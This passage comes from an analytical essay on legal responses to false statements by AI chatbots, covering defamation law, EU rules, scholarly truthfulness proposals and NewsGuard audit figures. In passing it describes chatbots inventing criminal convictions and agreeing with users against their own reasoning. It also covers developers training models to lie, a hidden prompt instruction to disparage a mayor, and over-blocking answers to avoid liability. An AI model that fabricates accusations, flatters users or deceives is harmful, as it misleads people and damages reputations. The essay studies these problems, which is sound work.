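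The Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy, and asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust its model and pay a fine.

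By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb objected that the false information might remain inside the model. This is hard to establish because a model doesn't keep a file on each person that somebody could open and correct. In December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities said that whether a model contains personal data has to be assessed case by case. But the answer Holmen received was clearly about him, whether or not the model stores data about him.

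The GDPR requires fault only for some of its remedies. An authority can order a company to correct inaccurate data without proving that anyone was careless. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that a fine requires an intentional or negligent violation. For damages, the court presumes fault unless the company shows that it wasn't to blame.

### The new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may be a more direct route to damages. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software, including AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

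The directive offers the mayor little help, however, because harm to reputation isn't among the losses it covers. It covers damage to property, the loss of data that people don't use professionally, and death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. Under its preamble, purely economic loss and invasions of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves.

If the false accusation caused the mayor to suffer a diagnosed depression, the directive would cover that type of damage. The mayor would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, and the preamble says that information isn't a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the Court of Justice held that the inaccurate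 tip didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A claim over a chatbot is somewhat stronger, because the claimant could blame the software that generated the advice and not just the advice. National courts will have to decide whether that difference is enough.

### Injunctions, damages and over-blocking

The German rulings arguably avoid the question of fault only because the stakes are low. An injunction stops a falsehood from being repeated but doesn't compensate anyone for the harm it has already done. If the mayor lost an election because of the invented conviction, an order against repeating it would come too late. Damages for defamation in Germany normally require intent or negligence. Fault also matters when somebody breaks an injunction, since the Hamm judgment provides for fines only for culpable breaches.

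All this is also a good reason not to require fault for the order itself. Someone who only has to stop saying something false about the mayor loses little, whatever they believed. The order also makes fault much easier to prove later, because a company that repeats the accusation after a court has banned it can't claim ignorance. An injunction is less effective in practice when the chatbot's wording keeps changing. In Munich, the disputed text had disappeared by the time of the judgment, but the court still issued the order because it couldn't rule out that the algorithms would produce it again. German courts generally extend such orders to statements with the same essential meaning, so changing "bribery" to "taking bribes" wouldn't help the company.

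The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) raises the more serious objection that companies might respond by blocking too much. The clinic's filter did this on a small scale by suppressing the word "specialist" completely. The clinic had also employed real specialists, so a patient who asked about one of them might not have gotten a true answer. In an earlier noyb complaint about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI reportedly said that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about that person. A developer who feared lawsuits from politicians could likewise make its chatbot refuse all questions about their criminal records, which would prevent voters from using it to learn about real convictions.

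How far this happens will probably depend on whether a company can correct a false answer without suppressing the subject. LG München I thought Google could compare an overview with its source pages, and noted that Google hadn't backed up its claim that liability would make AI search impossible. Google's later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publishing company with the dubious business, which is more useful than no answer. But when a chatbot answers without searching, the company has no source pages to check the answer against, and refusing to answer may be the easiest way to comply.

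### Why an American mayor couldn't use the Munich rule

The US Supreme Court ruled out most of this approach in *Gertz*. States may not "impose liability without fault" even when the victim is a private person, at least on matters of public concern. An elected mayor has to prove actual malice. An American court that followed the Munich judgment in a claim for damages would therefore violate the Constitution, unless it decided that a chatbot's output isn't speech.

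American courts are also reluctant to ban statements in advance. Traditionally they didn't issue injunctions against libel at all. Some now do, but usually only after a full trial has established that the statement is false. The publishing company in Munich got its order about four months after the first false overview. A 2010 federal law, the SPEECH Act, stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards. The law hardly matters to a company with offices and customers in Germany, but it would make a German order difficult to enforce against a small American developer with neither.

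The American rule exists to keep newspapers from staying silent for fear of an honest mistake. A chatbot may not need the same protection against an order to stop repeating one particular falsehood, because its developer can obey the order without giving up any opinion or investigation of its own. But the precedents don't make an exception for machines, and a judge who created one would have to explain why voters who read the chatbot's true answers would have nothing to lose.

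## Standards for false output that do not depend on intent

An American judge who wanted to exempt chatbots from the actual malice rule would have to explain why they deserve less protection than newspapers. Ayres and Balkin (2024) offer an explanation in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Theirs is one of several proposals to replace the test of whether the speaker meant to deceive with a test of precautions or accuracy.

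### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin, who teach law at Yale, assume that current AI programs do not have human-like intentions. Many laws make liability depend on intent, so a company might escape liability by giving a person's job to a program. Ayres and Balkin think that using a program should not reduce the care anyone owes.

Courts already have two approaches for cases where they can't examine someone's mind. They can ascribe an intention, as when they treat people who knew that an injury was practically certain as if they had wanted it. Or they can ignore intentions and compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, as they do in negligence cases. Ayres and Balkin would use both approaches for AI and hold the people who design, deploy and use the programs responsible.

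They treat chatbots differently from newspapers because a program has no liberty to protect and can't fear a lawsuit. Courts ask what human speakers knew because people who fear lawsuits keep quiet, even about things that are true.

In libel cases, they would therefore compare a model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The model's designers would have to choose training text carefully, filter and test the output, and keep the model up to date. They would also have to warn users, but a warning wouldn't excuse a poor design.

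Ayres and Balkin would mostly leave users who publish a chatbot's text under ordinary libel law. But they would count it as actual malice to design a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure "whether or not it is true". The newspaper owner's instruction to disparage the mayor comes close to this, so the mayor might no longer have to show what the owner thought about a conviction. Ayres and Balkin also expect users to take reasonable steps to check the output before publishing it. For a user who believes the output, that is stricter than *Sullivan*, which protects honest but careless mistakes about elected officials.

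The weakest part of the proposal is its argument that a program doesn't fear lawsuits. Its developer may fear them and make the program block too much, a risk that the German rulings also carry. Ayres and Balkin answer a similar objection by saying that the law doesn't excuse a malicious libel just because some people would like to hear it. That is true, but blocking too much would also deprive people of accurate answers.

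Ayres and Balkin would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. If a chatbot invents a conviction, the voter will foreseeably believe it, so under this presumption the chatbot intends to mislead the voter. The presumption may be a useful fiction for a judge, but a fact-checker who adopted it would have to call nearly every hallucination disinformation.

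More recent writers are less willing to assume that AI has no intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. These factors could cover a model that works around obstacles to mislead somebody, but not one that gets a birthday wrong. A court would still need evidence about the model's aims, which is hard to get.

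*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey the laws that bind people. This doesn't remove the problem of intent in libel, because an agent can hardly apply a rule about actual malice to itself unless somebody decides what counts as its knowledge.

Developers might also object that nobody could have foreseen the exact sentence about the mayor. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that this defence misplaces responsibility when the harm was foreseeable and only the way it came about was unclear. The same reasoning seems to apply to false accusations, because developers can predict this kind of output even if they can't predict its wording.

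### Negligent falsehoods

Ayres and Balkin judge the conduct of people, whereas *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) starts with the statement an AI system makes. It proposes penalising "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this.

Suppose a chatbot flatly states that the mayor was convicted of bribery. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators check the court's register, decide how likely the statement is to be false, and then ask whether AI systems of the time, given the same information, could have noticed the error. If other chatbots reply that they can find no conviction, this one was negligent. If it relied on a forgery that looked exactly like the court's website, perhaps no system could have noticed, and Evans and colleagues would penalise nobody for the chatbot's answer. But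 if the chatbot had no good reason to trust the page, they would hold the developer responsible, or whoever gave the system its instructions.

The standard ignores why the system made the statement. Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, so that a system must assert only what it believes, but saw several problems. Outsiders can't easily check what a system believes, and a developer could build one that is hard to interpret. Training that rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood might lead the system to believe the falsehood. And in a network of AI systems, the part that makes a false statement may not be the part that has the accurate information, just as a company's spokesperson may unknowingly repeat a falsehood. Lie detectors have performed poorly on models with hidden beliefs, which supports the worry that beliefs are hard to check.

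They also rejected a standard based on damage, because tracing a false belief to its effects is expensive and some victims never learn that anyone misled them.

A system can meet the standard by expressing doubt, for example by saying "Some people say the mayor took bribes, but I can find no court record." On questions where well-informed people disagree, evaluators would penalise overconfidence but not the answer itself. The minimum standard could rise as the technology improves.

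If every chatbot invents criminal convictions for obscure people, comparing one with the others won't make its developer look negligent. Eric Goldman raised a similar worry about *Walters*, where the largest company in an industry helped set the standard of care for itself. Regulators could reduce the problem by considering what developers could feasibly have built as well as what they released.

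Somebody also has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. They suggest that the rules focus on egregious falsehoods, and that evaluators publish their reasons and remain open to revising their verdicts. Such a rule would work well for false claims that someone was convicted of a crime, which a court register can usually settle, but poorly for claims about the effects of the minimum wage.

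In July 2023, 27 scholars and digital rights advocates met in New York to discuss the subject. *Regulating Large Language Models* (Friedl and Nicholas, 2024) reports that the participants generally preferred rules for specific sectors and risks to broad "truthfulness obligations". They expected serious First Amendment challenges to rules that dictated standards or sources for identifying misinformation. One participant pointed out that companies already have a commercial reason to make their models more truthful, since business customers want accurate software. That incentive probably does less to protect a mayor's reputation, because the mayor isn't the customer.

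### Careless speech

Both proposals work best for a clear falsehood. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are more concerned about "careless speech", their term for answers that are slightly wrong, one-sided or too confident.

An answer counts as careless speech if it responds to a factual prompt, looks authoritative, and has at least one of these defects: it contains an error, omits vital context, relies on a single school of thought, fails to signal uncertainty, lacks references, or misreports them. In December 2023, for example, somebody asked Microsoft's Bing why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but Bing described a scandal and linked to a newspaper story about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump.

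Wachter and colleagues say that a model can't care or fail to care about the truth. They trace the carelessness to the companies' design decisions, such as prioritizing helpfulness over accuracy. They also think "bullshit" is an incomplete description of current chatbots, because developers do train them to be truthful, though not as an overriding aim.

Researchers who searched European law for a general duty to tell the truth found only limited ones, for example in science and education. The most promising precedent was a 2013 German judgment against Google, whose autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" beside a businessman's name. Even in that case, Google had to act only after it learned of the problem.

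Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models. The companies would have to align their models with reliable evidence, use a wide range of sources and report publicly on how they do it. The public would take part in decisions about contentious subjects, so that neither a company nor a government became the sole judge of truth.

This duty is much broader than a ban on negligent falsehoods, and harder to enforce. An answer can be true and still count as careless because it favours one school of philosophy. Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about particular cases, which makes the concept better suited to guiding design than to justifying fines. The duty also offers the mayor little, since a company could consult the public and diversify its sources, and its chatbot could still falsely report a conviction. For such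 immediate harm, Wachter and colleagues would rely on existing libel law.

Chatbots have improved since 2024 in ways that partly address the criticism. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT about a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But the report also mentions a study in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. Few of the unsupported claims were fabrications, roughly as Wachter and colleagues would predict.

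### Systemic risks in European law

The EU has two laws that require companies to manage some risks from false output. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include foreseeable negative effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights.

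These risks can exist without intentional manipulation. Article 34 requires companies to analyse how manipulation of their service, for example through fake accounts, influences the risks, but this is one factor among several. A search engine that gave thousands of voters the wrong election date could create a systemic risk even if nobody had manipulated it. The European Commission seems to read the Act this way. In 2024 it demanded information from Microsoft about the AI features in Bing, and its listed concerns included hallucinations, deepfakes and automated manipulation.

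The strictest duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. It designated Google Search, Bing, Facebook and X in April 2023, so those duties can apply to AI Overviews and Grok's public replies on X as parts of those services. It is less clear whether the Act covers separate chatbots. Wachter and colleagues cite an argument that companies providing language models fall outside it because they don't merely transmit or host other people's information. ChatGPT's search feature might still count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for the feature in the six months to September 2025, and the Commission was still considering whether to designate it at the end of 2025.

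In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The investigation mainly concerned sexualised images, not false statements, but the Commission can judge whether X's precautions were adequate without deciding what anyone at X intended.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and foreseeable effects, so the duties apply even if nobody intends the harm. The accompanying voluntary code of practice is narrower. It lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk to assess and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which fits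 an influence operation better than an ordinary mistake.

Purpose matters more in the AI Act's list of banned practices. Article 5 prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, even if the distortion is an effect rather than the objective. A hallucination probably doesn't qualify, because nobody chose a deceptive technique. The newspaper owner's hidden instruction is more likely to qualify, though it might be hard to prove that any voter suffered significant harm.

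Neither law does much to help a small-town mayor when a chatbot gives false answers about them. A few hundred such answers may never amount to a systemic risk, and a fine would go into public funds rather than to the mayor. The AI Act's rule that chatbots must disclose that they are machines doesn't help either because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, users can't tell from the disclosure whether an answer is true.

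### Refusing and answering

A standard that penalises only false statements rewards a system for saying nothing. Evans and colleagues note that a system that has no beliefs and makes no statements would satisfy their definitions perfectly, so a regulator has to measure usefulness as well as truth.

NewsGuard's regular test of leading chatbots shows how the two can conflict. Each edition of its *AI False Claims Monitor* puts ten false claims circulating online to every chatbot, each in the same innocent, leading and malign versions as in the Pravda audit. NewsGuard then records whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no real answer.

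| Edition | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The first row comes from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* and the third from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the two Augusts and attributes the change to web search, which let chatbots answer questions they used to decline but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

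Between those two editions, the 31 percentage points of non-answers became 17 points of falsehoods and 14 points of debunkings. Answering more often was therefore an improvement only if a debunking does at least 1.2 times as much good as a repeated falsehood does harm. Measured from July 2024, however, falsehoods rose by only 5 points and debunkings by 24, which is an improvement unless a falsehood does about five times as much harm as a debunking does good. The result depends heavily on the starting month, and NewsGuard's headline used one with few falsehoods. Each edition also has only ten claims, and some are harder than others.

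In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of their answers, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That rate was lower than in August 2025 but higher than in July 2025.

None of these percentages is the error rate for ordinary questions. NewsGuard picks claims that are already misleading people, and two thirds of its prompts either assume the claim is true or ask for help spreading it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls this "a feature, not a bug", because real users include people with agendas. That is a fair reason to test such prompts, but not to average the results across all prompt types, which has the same drawback as in the Pravda audit. NewsGuard also sells its own AI answer service and advertises it by pointing to other chatbots' failures.

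In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots without malign prompts, asking each one a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and failed outright less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines. Google objected that even these questions were "rare" and not typical of what people ask. Still, leading questions seem to be a weakness. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that an audit of six chatbots on current news found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

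After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. This would fully comply with a rule against falsehoods, even though readers don't see a correction in place of the summaries.

### Four questions in place of one

A content policy could combine these ideas by asking who originated the claim, who knew it was false, who had notice, and what harm is likely. Asking who knew still concerns a state of mind, but knowledge is usually easier to prove than a wish to deceive.

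In the mayor's case, the model invented the conviction, so the company running it is the party that can stop the claim. Nobody knew or had notice that the claim was false. The likely harm is serious, because voters may reject an innocent candidate. The company should therefore correct the error by stopping the false answer and, if it keeps records of conversations, telling the users who received it. There is no account to ban, and damages would require some proof of carelessness.

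If the mayor then sends the company the court's register and the chatbot repeats the accusation a month later, only the answers about knowledge and notice change, but the case for damages is much stronger. The table applies the same questions to all six cases.

| Case | Who originated the claim? | Who knew it was false? | Who had notice? | Likely harm | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
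| 1. Model invents the conviction | The model | Nobody | Nobody, until the mayor complains | Voters misled one at a time | Correction; damages if the company ignores a complaint |
| 2. Liar orders and posts the article | The liar | The liar | The liar needed none | A public accusation | Correction, account ban, damages from the liar |
| 3. Believer orders and posts it | Whoever began the rumour | Not the believer | The believer, if somebody sent proof | The same public accusation | Label or correction; a ban or damages if the believer ignores proof |
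| 4. Owner's instruction to disparage | The model, following the instruction | Perhaps nobody | The newspaper, if staff read the logs | Many readers misled by a trusted local source | Correction, a label disclosing the instruction, a ban by the developer, damages from the newspaper |
| 5. Outsider plants fake court reports | The outsider | The outsider | The search company, once somebody reports the page | Voters misled through several chatbots | Correction, removal from search results, damages from the outsider |
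| 6. Answer agrees, against the model's own reasoning | Whoever began the rumour | No person, but arguably the model | The developer, if its tests show the habit | A false belief becomes firmer | Correction; damages if the developer ignores a complaint |

A false output needs a correction whether or not anyone intended it, because readers end up with the same false belief either way. The German courts that grant injunctions without proof of fault already separate this remedy from punishment, and TikTok's and Meta's rules on harmful falsehoods make a similar distinction. The remedies differ mainly when somebody knew the truth or ignored a complaint.

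The test leaves some cases unsettled. It suggests that the newspaper would owe damages even if the owner never thought about a conviction, because an instruction to disparage somebody foreseeably produces falsehoods. American law might not allow those damages for an elected mayor, unless courts adopted Ayres and Balkin's rule about prompts. The case of the model that agrees with the user is also hard to resolve. The company arguably knew from the first answer if the model's written reasoning counts as knowledge, but otherwise it can wait for a complaint.

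### What the law loses without intent

The table can treat the liar and the believer differently only because it takes into account who knew the claim was false. A policy based solely on the article and its likely harm would have to treat them alike. Banning both would give people reason to keep quiet about things they sincerely believed, including true accusations they couldn't yet prove. If the policy labelled both instead, the liar would lose very little and could invent another conviction soon afterwards.

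Most people also think that lying is worse than being wrong, even when the damage is the same. Someone who spreads a false claim about a mayor but believes it may owe the mayor a correction and an apology for not checking, while a liar has exploited the voters' trust. If a regulator gave both the same penalty, it would wrongly suggest to the believer's neighbours that the believer had lied.

Intent also helps predict what somebody will do next. A believer who sees the court's register may well delete the article, but the liar already knew the mayor was innocent, so it gives him no new reason to. Even a platform that cared only about preventing harm would therefore want to know which of them it was dealing with.

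Ayres and Balkin quote the US Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Counterman v. Colorado*, which requires prosecutors in cases about threats to prove that the speaker had a culpable state of mind. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that the requirement would shield some harmful speech, but thought that people would censor themselves without it. Ayres and Balkin want objective standards for programs because this concern about self-censorship doesn't apply to programs. They still regard the person who writes the prompt as having intentions.

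Companies can also lie through their models. If one developer's model invents the mayor's conviction by accident and another developer trains its model to make the same accusation, both outputs count as negligent falsehoods. Evans and colleagues allow that later standards might consider whether an untruth was motivated or random. Until they do, an executive who ordered the smear could face the same penalty as a competitor who tested too little, and could describe the false accusation to the public as a quality problem.
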